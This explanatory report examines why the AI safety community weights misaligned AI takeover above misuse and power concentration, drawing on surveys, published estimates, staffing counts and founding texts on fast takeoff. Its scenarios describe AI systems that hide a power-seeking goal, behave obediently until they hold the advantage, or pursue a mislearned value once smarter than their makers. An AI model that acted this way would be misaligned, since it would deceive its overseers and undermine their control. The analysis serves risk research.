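# Why the AI safety community gives misaligned takeover most weight: probability, origins, neglectedness and skills

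## What a risk allocation is and what could explain one

A risk allocation is the way a person or a field divides its concern among different dangers. In this report, the artificial intelligence (AI) safety community means the researchers, funders and writers whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. They have given most of their attention to one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a reference page from AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, lists several routes to disaster, including AI that empowers people with bad goals and AI that speeds up destructive competition. It puts control of the future by malign AI agents first, as apparently the most discussed extinction scenario.

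The AI safety community's emphasis on misaligned takeover may simply reflect how likely it is. It may also partly reflect who started the field, how few people once worked in it, and what skills they had. Testing these explanations requires defining each kind of catastrophe and specifying whether the emphasis is in people's estimates of the danger or in the work they do to address it.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

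In a *misaligned takeover*, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity. Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi describe one in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025), written for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on which problems to spend their careers on. A company builds a system that works roughly as well as a person, and the incentives to copy it are so large that hundreds of millions of copies are soon at work. The original system hid a goal of gaining power, and every copy shares that goal. The copies earn money, do research and speed up robotics, and many people conclude that the old fears were overblown. The copies wait until they hold the advantage, and by the time anyone learns otherwise, shutting them down could collapse the economy.

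The usual reason for expecting such a goal is "instrumental convergence": power and resources help with almost any aim, so a capable system with almost any long-term aim has a reason to acquire them. The thesis owes most of its influence to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*

*Misuse* means that people use AI that obeys them to cause catastrophic harm. A common example is a developer openly releasing a capable model, which terrorists then use to help them build a biological weapon. According to AI Impacts, AI might make this risk worse because a terrorist group can currently recruit only from the tiny fraction of talented people who share its ideology, and that limit weakens once money can buy skilled thinking for any purpose.

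*Power concentration* means that a small group of humans gains extreme and lasting power through AI. In *Extreme power concentration* (80,000 Hours, 2025), Rose Hadshar describes a fictional scenario in which this happens without soldiers. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists can. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, the council's models forecast economic collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives of the two companies could seize the council openly, but they don't need to.

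The sudden form of power concentration is an AI-enabled coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which military robots secretly loyal to the head of an AI company pass every security test, then carry out a coup once the army deploys them. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. A ruler who can replace them all with AI systems no longer faces that check.

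Even people who work on power concentration disagree about what it covers. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post that introduced her article, Hadshar reported that some worry about a handful of rulers and others about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Some fear deliberate seizures of power, and others fear economic forces that favour the few without anyone intending it.

### Why the borders are disputed

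The standard classifications disagree about where power concentration belongs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat it as a form of misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a taxonomy of AI dangers, puts it under "systemic" risks, next to mass unemployment. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ranks it beside takeover by AI. A sentence in Claude's constitution, reprinted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), lists global takeover by AIs and by a group of humans, including Anthropic's own staff, among the most catastrophic outcomes.

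These are partly matters of labelling, but they also involve a real disagreement. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse seems to depend on AI that is at least sufficiently aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its users want. Someone using AI to build a dictatorship, for example, would need it to follow orders. If that is right, how people divide the risk between AI takeover and human abuse depends largely on whether they expect technical alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, to succeed.

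Forethought points to a case that doesn't fit this division. A deceptively misaligned system, one that behaves well while concealing other goals, looks just as obedient as a loyal one. A general could use such systems to stage a successful coup, then rule until the systems took power for themselves. Forethought and 80,000 Hours both acknowledge that visible misalignment would deter plotters, since the AI might turn on them. So human and AI takeover exclude each other only to the extent that people can tell whether their AI is misaligned. In the general's case, the world ends up under AI control, so it is a misaligned takeover by the definition above, but stopping the coup would have prevented it.

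Several years earlier, *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) raised a more ordinary difficulty, which is that one catastrophe can fit several of the usual categories. The categories depend on who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse the people involved wanted it, in misalignment the AI wanted it and its creators did not, and in an accident nobody in power wanted it. Grace imagines Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. He suspects that if everyone buys one, such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys it anyway because it will save his firm. When the systems eventually hand the universe's resources to thriving 21st-century businesses, Bob has misused AI, the AI was misaligned, and the legislators who left the choice to Bob may have had an accident. Grace thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future,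 not an unusual case.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had already traced the trouble to a habit of looking only at the last step before the harm. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Calling it an accident is accurate but does little to help prevent another. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers felt pressure at the time to impress a new chief executive, and they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad.

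Richard Ngo's *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) challenges the categories most directly, by proposing to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. People now use AI as a tool, but once AI systems act as agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something on its own. After that first step, events will look much the same as if the AI had chosen the goal itself.

Ngo gave technical and political reasons against dividing risks into misalignment and misuse. Developers use much the same machinery to monitor an AI for misalignment as to monitor its users for misuse, and finding an AI that will one day switch to a hidden policy resembles finding a planted backdoor. Politically, the categories lump together threats that call for opposite responses. Open release of models looks reckless if the fear is terrorists with biological weapons. But it may help defenders against states,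 which have built most of the worst such weapons and will have the AI regardless. Ngo would rather speak of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, and sort coalitions by size. He said defenders usually don't need to know who is in charge inside a coalition.

This is persuasive as advice about defences, but less so for forecasting. How many people with access to powerful AI would try to seize a country depends on human beings and institutions, whereas the chance that training produces a hidden goal depends on machine learning, so evidence about one is of little use in estimating the other. The two risks also have to be kept separate when a safeguard against one increases the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since they make AI more useful to whoever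 controls it.

The border between takeover and power concentration also affects how much weight each gets. A person might see a 20 percent chance of catastrophe from AI, made up of 10 percentage points for AI that seizes power by itself, 6 for harm by humans who stay in control, and 4 for coups whose leaders later lose control to their own AI systems. Takeover makes up 70 percent of her total if she counts those coups as takeovers, but 50 percent if she counts them as power concentration, even though her estimates are the same in both cases.

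### Probability share and effort share

The percentage in that example is a *probability share*, the part of someone's total estimated AI risk that they assign to one kind of catastrophe. An *effort share* is the part of the community's people and money that goes to one kind. Writers on AI risk often use words like "focus" and "priority" for both, so readers can mistake a fact about where people work for a fact about how likely a catastrophe is.

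A person can think two risks equally likely and still be right to put all of her work into one. Suppose a programmer thinks misaligned takeover and an AI-enabled coup are equally bad and each have a 5 percent chance of happening. If she spent her career on technical alignment, she would cut the takeover risk by one part in ten thousand. If she spent it on the law of military command, which she knows nothing about, she would cut the coup risk by one part in a hundred thousand. Spending all of her time on alignment would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 in a million, while splitting it evenly would lower it by 2.75 in a million.

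The same reasoning does not carry over directly to a whole community. One career is too small to use up the best opportunities in a field, but a thousand careers may do so, and the next person then does more good elsewhere. So a person who works on only one risk needs no special explanation, but a very lopsided split of effort across the community does. That split could still be a good one if the neglected problem is hard to work on or few people have the skills for it.

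80,000 Hours' advice on extreme power concentration is an example of this gap. The organisation ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but advises only readers who are well placed to help to work on it directly. It tells most readers to bear the problem in mind for now, because the thinking is at an early stage and badly executed plans could backfire, for instance by giving power-seekers ideas. Judging by staff numbers alone would therefore give the false impression that 80,000 Hours thinks the danger is small.

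### Four explanations, and how to tell them apart

Four explanations for the weight on takeover recur, in one form or another:

- The weighting follows probability: takeover really is the likeliest catastrophe on the evidence, and people have judged it correctly.
- The field inherited it from founding texts, which were about superintelligent machines that escape human control, and later arrivals took on the emphasis along with the vocabulary.
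- It reflects neglectedness: so few people once worked on technical alignment that one more could do unusual good there.
- It reflects the skills and prior views of those who joined, many of whom could do technical work or already found the takeover argument convincing.

All four explanations can apply to the same person. A mathematician might read a book about superintelligence, find that hardly anyone is working on the problem, notice that it suits her training, and also be right about the odds. All four can apply to a field too, and nobody can tell from its risk allocation alone how much each one contributed.

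The last three could also explain a lopsided effort share even if everyone's probability share is accurate. This is easy to see for neglectedness and skills, but it also holds for inheritance, because a field whose courses, grants and research groups grew up around alignment will keep hiring for alignment even if everyone in it has accurate estimates. The work's lean toward takeover is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the estimates are wrong. To argue that they are, a critic has to show that the field's history or hiring influenced the estimates.

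We could distinguish the explanations by how estimates move when something else changes. If estimates follow probability, they should respond to evidence about AI systems in both directions. Good evidence that training reliably produces the intended goals, for example, should lower the share for takeover and raise the share for human abuse. An inherited emphasis would shift late or not at all. 80,000 Hours replaced its 2022 article on existential risk from AI with a 2025 article on power-seeking systems, and Zershaaneh Qureshi explained that the old article had made a mostly theoretical case while the new one draws on recent experiments. A defender can say that a prediction came true, and a sceptic can answer that the main worry stayed the same while the arguments for it changed. Both readings fit, so seeing how estimates respond to evidence that takeover is less likely would be a much better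 test.

Staffing provides another test. If neglectedness explains the allocation, work should shift toward other risks as more people work on alignment, while estimates of takeover risk stay roughly the same. The field has grown from about 300 people in 2022 to a few thousand, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, compared with a few dozen working on AI-driven power concentration. Estimates of takeover risk can fall somewhat if the new staff reduce the danger, but they should not fall merely because more people are working on the problem.

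The community's weighting may also depend on who belongs to it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people worried about misuse turned to experts in fields such as biotechnology for lessons, while people worried about accidents turned to machine learning scientists and engineers. They wanted social scientists and historians included as well. If skills and prior views drive the weighting, the community's average estimate should shift when such people join, even if no existing member changes their mind. Surveys that follow the same people over several years could detect this, whereas comparing yearly averages would not show whether the members or their views had changed. Even then, a gap between old and new members would need careful interpretation, since a historian of coups who rates coups as likely may have arrived with a prejudice or may just know more about them.

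## How far estimates and effort lean toward takeover

### The 2020 survey

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed members of the AI safety community, and they published the results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They wrote to 135 people, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and got 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause, with a sixth option for anything else.

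Three of the five scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals. In the first, which the researchers called "Superintelligence" after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The other two come from "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In one, training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence but behave well until some shock gives them a reason to stop. In the other, AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander gives the example of a robot policeman that is built to reduce the crime rate and makes crimes as hard as possible to report.

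In the remaining two scenarios, humans do the damage. One is a war that would not have ended in catastrophe without AI. The second covers any other deliberate misuse, and Alexander's examples include terrorists with new weapons, a dictatorship that crushes dissent forever, and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy. Power concentration had no category of its own, so a respondent who worried about it had to put it under misuse, or perhaps under "other".

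| Scenario | Average share of the risk | Is it misaligned takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| One superintelligent AI | 16% | Yes |
| Many AIs that seek influence | 16% | Yes |
| AIs with easy-to-measure goals | 18% | Arguably |
| War | 15–18% | No |
| Other misuse | 15–18% | No |
| Anything else | 25% | In some cases |

Some very high answers pulled the averages above the medians, which were between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios and 20 percent for "other". The averages add up to slightly more than 100 percent, perhaps because the researchers told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

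The total for misaligned takeover depends on how strictly one reads the term. The superintelligence scenario alone gets 16 percent. Adding the scenario with influence-seeking AIs, which also end up with lasting control that nobody meant them to have, brings the total to about 32 percent. The easy-to-measure scenario is harder to classify. People lose only "some influence" over the future, and there may be no particular moment when AIs take over. But the survey describes the loss as permanent, and the AIs have goals that nobody wanted them to have. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett counted this scenario with the other two, which brings the total to 50 percent for the median respondent and 49 percent on average. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since at least a few of the people who chose "other" described variations on the same three scenarios, but it would stay just under 75 percent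 even if all of them had.

So in 2020 these researchers thought about half of the risk came from misaligned takeover. According to Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, most of the community's discussion was already about takeover, and the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the other four, although respondents rated all five about equally likely. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they now thought the superintelligence scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field. The three warned that this might only mean that people had come to expect some other catastrophe first.

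"About half" describes the group much better than it describes any one respondent. Almost all respondents (96 percent) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10 percent or less, and 64 percent did so for three or more. Yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. The middle half of the answers on superintelligence ran from 5 to 20 percent. Answers on that scenario typically differed from the average by 13 percentage points. The difference would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

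Their estimates of the total risk varied even more. Alexander reports a median of about 10 percent, with individual answers from 0.1 to 100 percent. He also found that people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical people worried more about failures to solve hard optimisation problems. Judging by eye from the graphs, he put the difference at roughly 10 versus 15 percent for a given scenario. This mild tilt could arise because people's work shapes their beliefs or because they choose work on what already worries them.

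A flaw in the question may have lowered the figure for takeover. The researchers defined a catastrophe due to AI as any that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built one. Respondents who thought of this case would have had to put some of their probability outside the three takeover scenarios. When a reader raised it, the survey team replied that they had meant to include it but should have made that clearer, and guessed that most respondents hadn't thought of it.

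### Christiano's 46 percent

In April 2023 Christiano, who by then ran the Alignment Research Center, published his own answers to several versions of the question of how likely AI is to lead to a really bad outcome. He gave absolute probabilities and said which ones overlapped, so readers can break down his figures in a way they can't with the survey's.

He put the chance of AI takeover at 22 percent. That includes a 15 percent chance that systems built by humans take over, and a 7 percent chance that those systems stay under control but build smarter ones that take over. By takeover he meant that AI systems govern the world and that people have failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping humans. He didn't assume that everyone dies, or even that the future is objectively terrible.

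He gave a further 9 points to most humans dying for some other reason, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct result of powerful AI or during the rapid change that follows it. He gave the last 15 points to other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or humanity driving itself crazy. With the earlier points, these add up to 46 percent, his probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete.

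Takeover is 22 of those 46 points, or 48 percent, which is very close to the survey's median. That share also agrees with rougher numbers he gave in a separate exchange, about 20 percent for misalignment this century and perhaps 40 percent for all existential risk from AI. But the same post also supports other shares. He puts the chance that most people die within ten years at 20 percent, and takeover accounts for 11 of those 20 points, or 55 percent. If takeover includes only cases involving systems that humans build themselves, its share of the 46 points drops to a third.

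Christiano warned readers not to put much weight on these numbers, which he described as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only the 15 percent for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job, and he had thought about the other questions only in passing. The gap between 48 and 55 percent is therefore too small to mean anything. His view that takeover accounts for about half the danger is more reliable, though he had thought much less about the other half, the dangers that don't involve takeover.

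Christiano's figures also assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. When asked what would happen if nobody did, he raised his estimate for human-built systems from 15 percent to about 50 percent. This matters when comparing risk with effort, because a danger can look moderate in a forecast when the forecaster expects a lot of work on it. Cutting that work because the remaining risk is small would be a mistake. Christiano didn't estimate the risks of war or dystopia without preventive effort, so his numbers don't show how the risks would compare if everyone neglected them equally.

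One commenter on his post gave almost the same probability of takeover but a very different probability share. They first set aside a 33 percent chance that events would fit none of the usual categories. In the remaining cases, they gave a 10 percent chance to an existential catastrophe from misuse. If that didn't happen, they gave a 60 percent chance that people would solve alignment before an AI could take over the world and a 40 percent chance that the takeover would come first. This works out at 24 percent for takeover and 31 percent for all catastrophes, so takeover makes up more than three quarters of the total.

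Christiano and the commenter disagreed about how fragile the rest of the world is. The commenter thought it "really robust", so that derailing it would take active effort. Christiano thought it reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other lasting failures, which have no outside feedback to correct them. A person can thus give takeover a large share of the probability because they fear AI or because they trust human institutions, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

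### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent estimates tend to divide the danger into different categories. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, called the risk of such coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. This comes close to giving the two risks equal weight, but importance covers severity as well as likelihood, and he gave no percentages.

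William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours and set up Forethought, gave estimates in 2026, but he divided the future by whether civilisation continues. He gave a less than 1 percent chance that an event before 2100 would keep Earth's life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50 percent chance that one would meaningfully change how valuable civilisation's long-term future is. Both AI takeover and rule by a few humans could be events of the second kind. Even if AI did disempower humanity, he thought the human species had a more than 50 percent chance of lasting past 2100, and perhaps 80 percent or more.

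Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his probability of doom at about 12 percent and of human extinction by 2050 at 9 percent or more. Extinction by 2050 thus makes up at least three quarters of his total. Christiano gave 20 of his 46 points to most humans dying, which need not mean all of them, so the nearest equivalent share for him is less than about 43 percent. The two disagree about how deadly a catastrophe would be, but their figures can't be used to divide the risk between AI takeover and human misrule, because a takeover may leave people alive and a war between humans may kill them.

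The clearest evidence on probability shares therefore still comes from 2020 and 2023. The shares may well have changed since then, because AI has changed a lot and people now write much more about power concentration.

### Where the people work

At the start of 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* put the number of people working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe at about 400, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical safety research. According to an organisation-by-organisation count, safety organisations employed the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time people by 2025, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The non-technical share had grown from about a quarter to almost half.

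That growth does not show that effort moved away from takeover, because the 2025 count grouped organisations by what they do and not by which catastrophe they hope to prevent. Someone who lobbies for tighter rules on AI companies may be worried about rogue AI, terrorists or the companies' own executives. Among the technical categories, interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model, and evaluations, which test what a model can and will do, could also help against several dangers. Research on jailbreaks, the tricks users try to make a model ignore its safeguards, mainly defends against misuse, yet it appears on the same list as alignment research. Of the 70 technical organisations, only one was in a category that referred to "lock-in", the risk that some set of rulers or values becomes permanent, and that organisation had two staff.

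The count also had sizeable errors in both directions. It listed ten full-time staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but a member of the group put the number at about 18. It listed 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. It left out researchers who do some safety work at organisations without "safety" in their name.

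In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours comes closer to counting people by type of risk. It estimates that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control (keeping AI systems in check if alignment fails), while the number is in the tens for many other risks from AI. The estimate of a few thousand that it gives elsewhere covers the wider field, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. Power concentration is one of the risks with fewer people, with a few dozen working on it and even fewer doing so full time.

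Money is harder to trace than headcounts. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants for work on AI-enabled power concentration, a $4 million programme, though it said more money was available privately. Grants for AI safety in general are hard to divide by risk, as the headcounts are, because a grant to study hidden goals in models isn't tied to one catastrophe.

Effort against misuse is the hardest to count because much of it happens in other fields, such as pandemic prevention. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on pandemic prevention, out of a total of probably under $10 billion aimed at the worst pandemics. An engineer who designs cheaper protective masks, or who sequences waste water to catch a new virus early, protects people from a terrorist with an AI assistant as much as from a natural outbreak, but no count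 of AI safety staff includes her. Courts, journalists and legislatures also work against concentrated power in its ordinary forms. The AI safety community could have a good reason to leave some dangers to others, so how it divides its effort doesn't show how society does.

### Comparing the two

In 2026 MacAskill guessed that the AI safety and effective altruism communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into extreme human power concentration. (Effective altruism is a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways to do good, and much of the safety community came from it.) That ratio would give AI safety about 91 to 99 percent of the effort that goes to the two together.

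The headcounts are consistent with this. If "a few dozen" means 40 people, the 1,000 people working on alignment and control outnumber those working on power concentration by 25 to one and make up about 96 percent of the two groups combined. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because MacAskill helped found 80,000 Hours and both estimates come from the same small circle.

The 91 to 99 percent figure and Christiano's 48 percent measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the community puts twice as much weight on takeover in its work as in its beliefs. Christiano's 48 percent is a share of all the catastrophes he considered, including wars, terrorism and collective madness, while MacAskill compared only two areas of work. Christiano also had no category for power concentration. A permanent dictatorship would presumably fall into his 15 points for other failures,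 but a power grab that sets off a devastating war could fall into his 9 points for deaths outside takeover. What MacAskill called AI safety includes work on misuse, so it is broader than work on takeover.

Christiano's estimates allow a rough check. He put takeover at 22 percent, so it would make up 91 percent of the combined risk from takeover and power concentration only if he put power concentration at about 2 percent, and 99 percent only if he put it at about 0.2 percent. Either figure would be less than a tenth of the 24 percentage points he gave to dangers other than takeover. If he gave power concentration all 15 of his points for other failures, takeover's share of the combined risk would be 59 percent. If only half of AI safety work is really about takeover, then at MacAskill's lower ratio takeover would get 83 percent of the effort on the two risks, and Christiano would need to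 put power concentration at about 4 percent for the shares to match.

A reader of the 2020 survey similarly assigned each scenario to the field of work that would prevent it. He concluded that work on cooperation would matter about half as much as work on hard alignment problems, before allowing for how neglected or tractable each was. One of the survey's authors objected that the scenarios overlap and that no field corresponds to just one of them. Certain kinds of cooperation, for instance, would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Similarly, 80,000 Hours counts alignment audits, in which testers look for hidden goals in a model, as a defence against both AI takeover and power concentration, because they make it harder for an AI or a human to tamper with a system's objectives. Counting auditors on both sides would narrow MacAskill's ten-to-one ratio, but it would take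 a great deal of shared work to bring it close to equal.

Effort therefore seems to lean further toward takeover than stated probability does, at least when the alternative is power concentration. The available figures don't show whether the same is true for misuse, because so much of the relevant work is part of biosecurity. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since it is based on MacAskill's guess about 2026 and on probabilities that a few dozen people gave in 2020 and one man gave in 2023. Those people may now take power concentration more seriously, as respondents to a small poll in February 2026 ranked it above misaligned AI as a priority. If so, the gap is wider than their old numbers imply.

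## The fast takeoff and the singleton in the founding texts

If people in the AI safety community inherited their concern with takeover, they got it from a small body of writing about superintelligence, dating from the 1950s to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. Its argument rests mostly on two ideas. A *fast takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI in days or months. A *singleton* is a world order in which one agent makes all the most important decisions. Someone who expects both will worry a lot about the goals of the first very capable machine, and less about terrorists, arms races or institutions that decay over decades.

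### Runaway machines, 1951 to 2014

In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists this among the early statements of the danger. The statistician Irving John Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, reasoned that a machine good enough at design could design a better machine, which would set off an "explosion". He thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

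The usual citation for the fast takeoff argument is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Meeting that condition later became a research field, but Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, complained in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

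Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, states that the institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008, and remarked that as far as he could tell there were no major works on the topic to cite.

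Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. Whether its chain reaction grew or died out depended on k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements. One improvement then yields about 1,700 in all (1 divided by 1 − 0.9994) before the process dies out. At 1.0006, the process keeps growing. Because a tiny change near 1 can make such a large difference, Yudkowsky concluded that an AI might make a huge jump in ability even if its builders had made only steady progress.

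Past the threshold, the speed of improvement still depends on how long each round lasts. At k = 1.0006, the number of improvements in each round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. That takes 19 hours if a round lasts a minute and 22 years if it lasts a week. Yudkowsky expected short rounds because transistors switch much faster than neurons fire. He imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by courier, and has primitive molecular machinery about a week later. He acknowledged that he had made this scenario up, and offered it to show that a fast mind need not wait for slow human industry.

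Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described a singleton as a world order with a single agency at the top. That agency's powers included preventing any threat to its own supremacy and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could all qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind.

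*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) added the term *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to achieve complete world domination. The holder might decline to use the advantage, but if it does use it, the result is a singleton. Brundage (2015), in a review, called the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier writing. Many later arrivals first met the argument there.

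### The argument step by step

Bostrom and Yudkowsky put the case in different ways and with many qualifications, but its core has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One AI system pulls far ahead of every rival.
2. It does so too fast for anyone else to respond.
3. Its makers find it hard to give it the goals they intend, and most other goals would give it a reason to seize power.
4. So the goals of that system decide the future, and they are probably bad ones.

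The economist Robin Hanson attacked the first premise in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts ("foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement). Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

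The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and his team had not taken over anything. Hanson thought this was because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

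He then listed factors that widen or narrow the best competitor's lead over the rest. A few crucial design choices widen it, as do prizes that go to whoever grabs them first. Leaked information, shared standards and trade between firms narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added other factors, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought this factor and the advantage that builds up from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't.

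Modern AI companies share methods, hire each other's staff and buy hardware from the same few suppliers, which looks much more like the world Hanson described. But Hanson's evidence concerns tools that people improve, so the record of the past few decades can't refute Yudkowsky's claim about what happens when the tools do the improving. That record does show that an early insight into a powerful technology isn't enough.

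The second premise affects which remedies could work. Yudkowsky distinguished strategies that need only one group to succeed, strategies that need a majority of people to behave well, and strategies that need everyone to. A majority strategy, such as laws requiring AI developers to report their safety methods, may suffice if most AIs turn out friendly and the few bad ones do limited damage, but it fails if the first AI past some threshold determines the outcome. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but his argument for preparing for one didn't depend on that. If people prepare for a jump that never comes, they can switch to a majority strategy with useful technical work already done, whereas if they prepare for slow growth and a jump comes, they lose everything.

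This is a good reason to put early effort into alignment even if the odds of a fast takeoff are modest. It provides little evidence about how probable takeover is compared with other catastrophes. It is also less convincing as a guide for a whole field, because a field that devotes nearly all its resources to preparing for a fast takeoff will have few treaties, laws or trained officials ready if growth is slow, and those also take years to develop.

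Yudkowsky based the third premise on the variety of possible minds. He wrote that any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He also discussed a proposal to train an AI to value human happiness by showing it smiling faces. The AI could behave well while it was less intelligent than its programmers, then later fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles, because these fit what it had learned to value. A system with an aim like this would seek power first, according to the instrumental convergence thesis.

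### What the first two premises leave little room for

The third premise is about AI and its goals, but the first two are about the world more broadly and affect every other danger on the list. Terrorists need time to build a weapon with an AI system after systems that capable arrive and before somebody controls everything. A war between powers armed with AI requires at least two powers to have comparable systems for long enough to fight. Slow institutional failure takes decades, and in Grace's story of Bob and his business software it took centuries. If one system goes from human level to world domination in a month, very little of this can happen.

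So a reader who accepted the first two premises would give takeover a large share of the risk without judging terrorists harmless or wars unlikely. A reader who drops those premises should move some of that share to the other dangers, which would then have time to happen.

The founding argument implies that war is unlikely after the takeoff, but it gives no reason to expect peace in the years before. States that expect a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage have a motive to attack first. Bostrom warned in his note on the singleton that trying to create one by force is risky while opponents still have significant power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats terrorism, destabilising weapons and loss of control of AI as dangers that states face together, and proposes that rival powers threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking AI dominance. Belief in a fast takeoff could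 therefore cause a war even if the belief is false.

Yudkowsky had a separate reason for worrying more about mistakes than about malice. He observed that few people would deliberately destroy the world, so a scenario in which somebody destroys it by mistake is very worrying. This argument is convincing about extinction but much less so about power, since a great many people have tried to rule as much of the world as they could.

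### The people who control the leading system

The first two premises don't require the winner to be an escaped AI. If one system pulls far ahead too fast for others to respond, and it does what its makers want, its makers decide the future. Hanson's UberTool was a company. He noted that small teams have sometimes suddenly gained disproportionate power, and that people who saw it coming judged the team's "friendliness" in the usual human ways.

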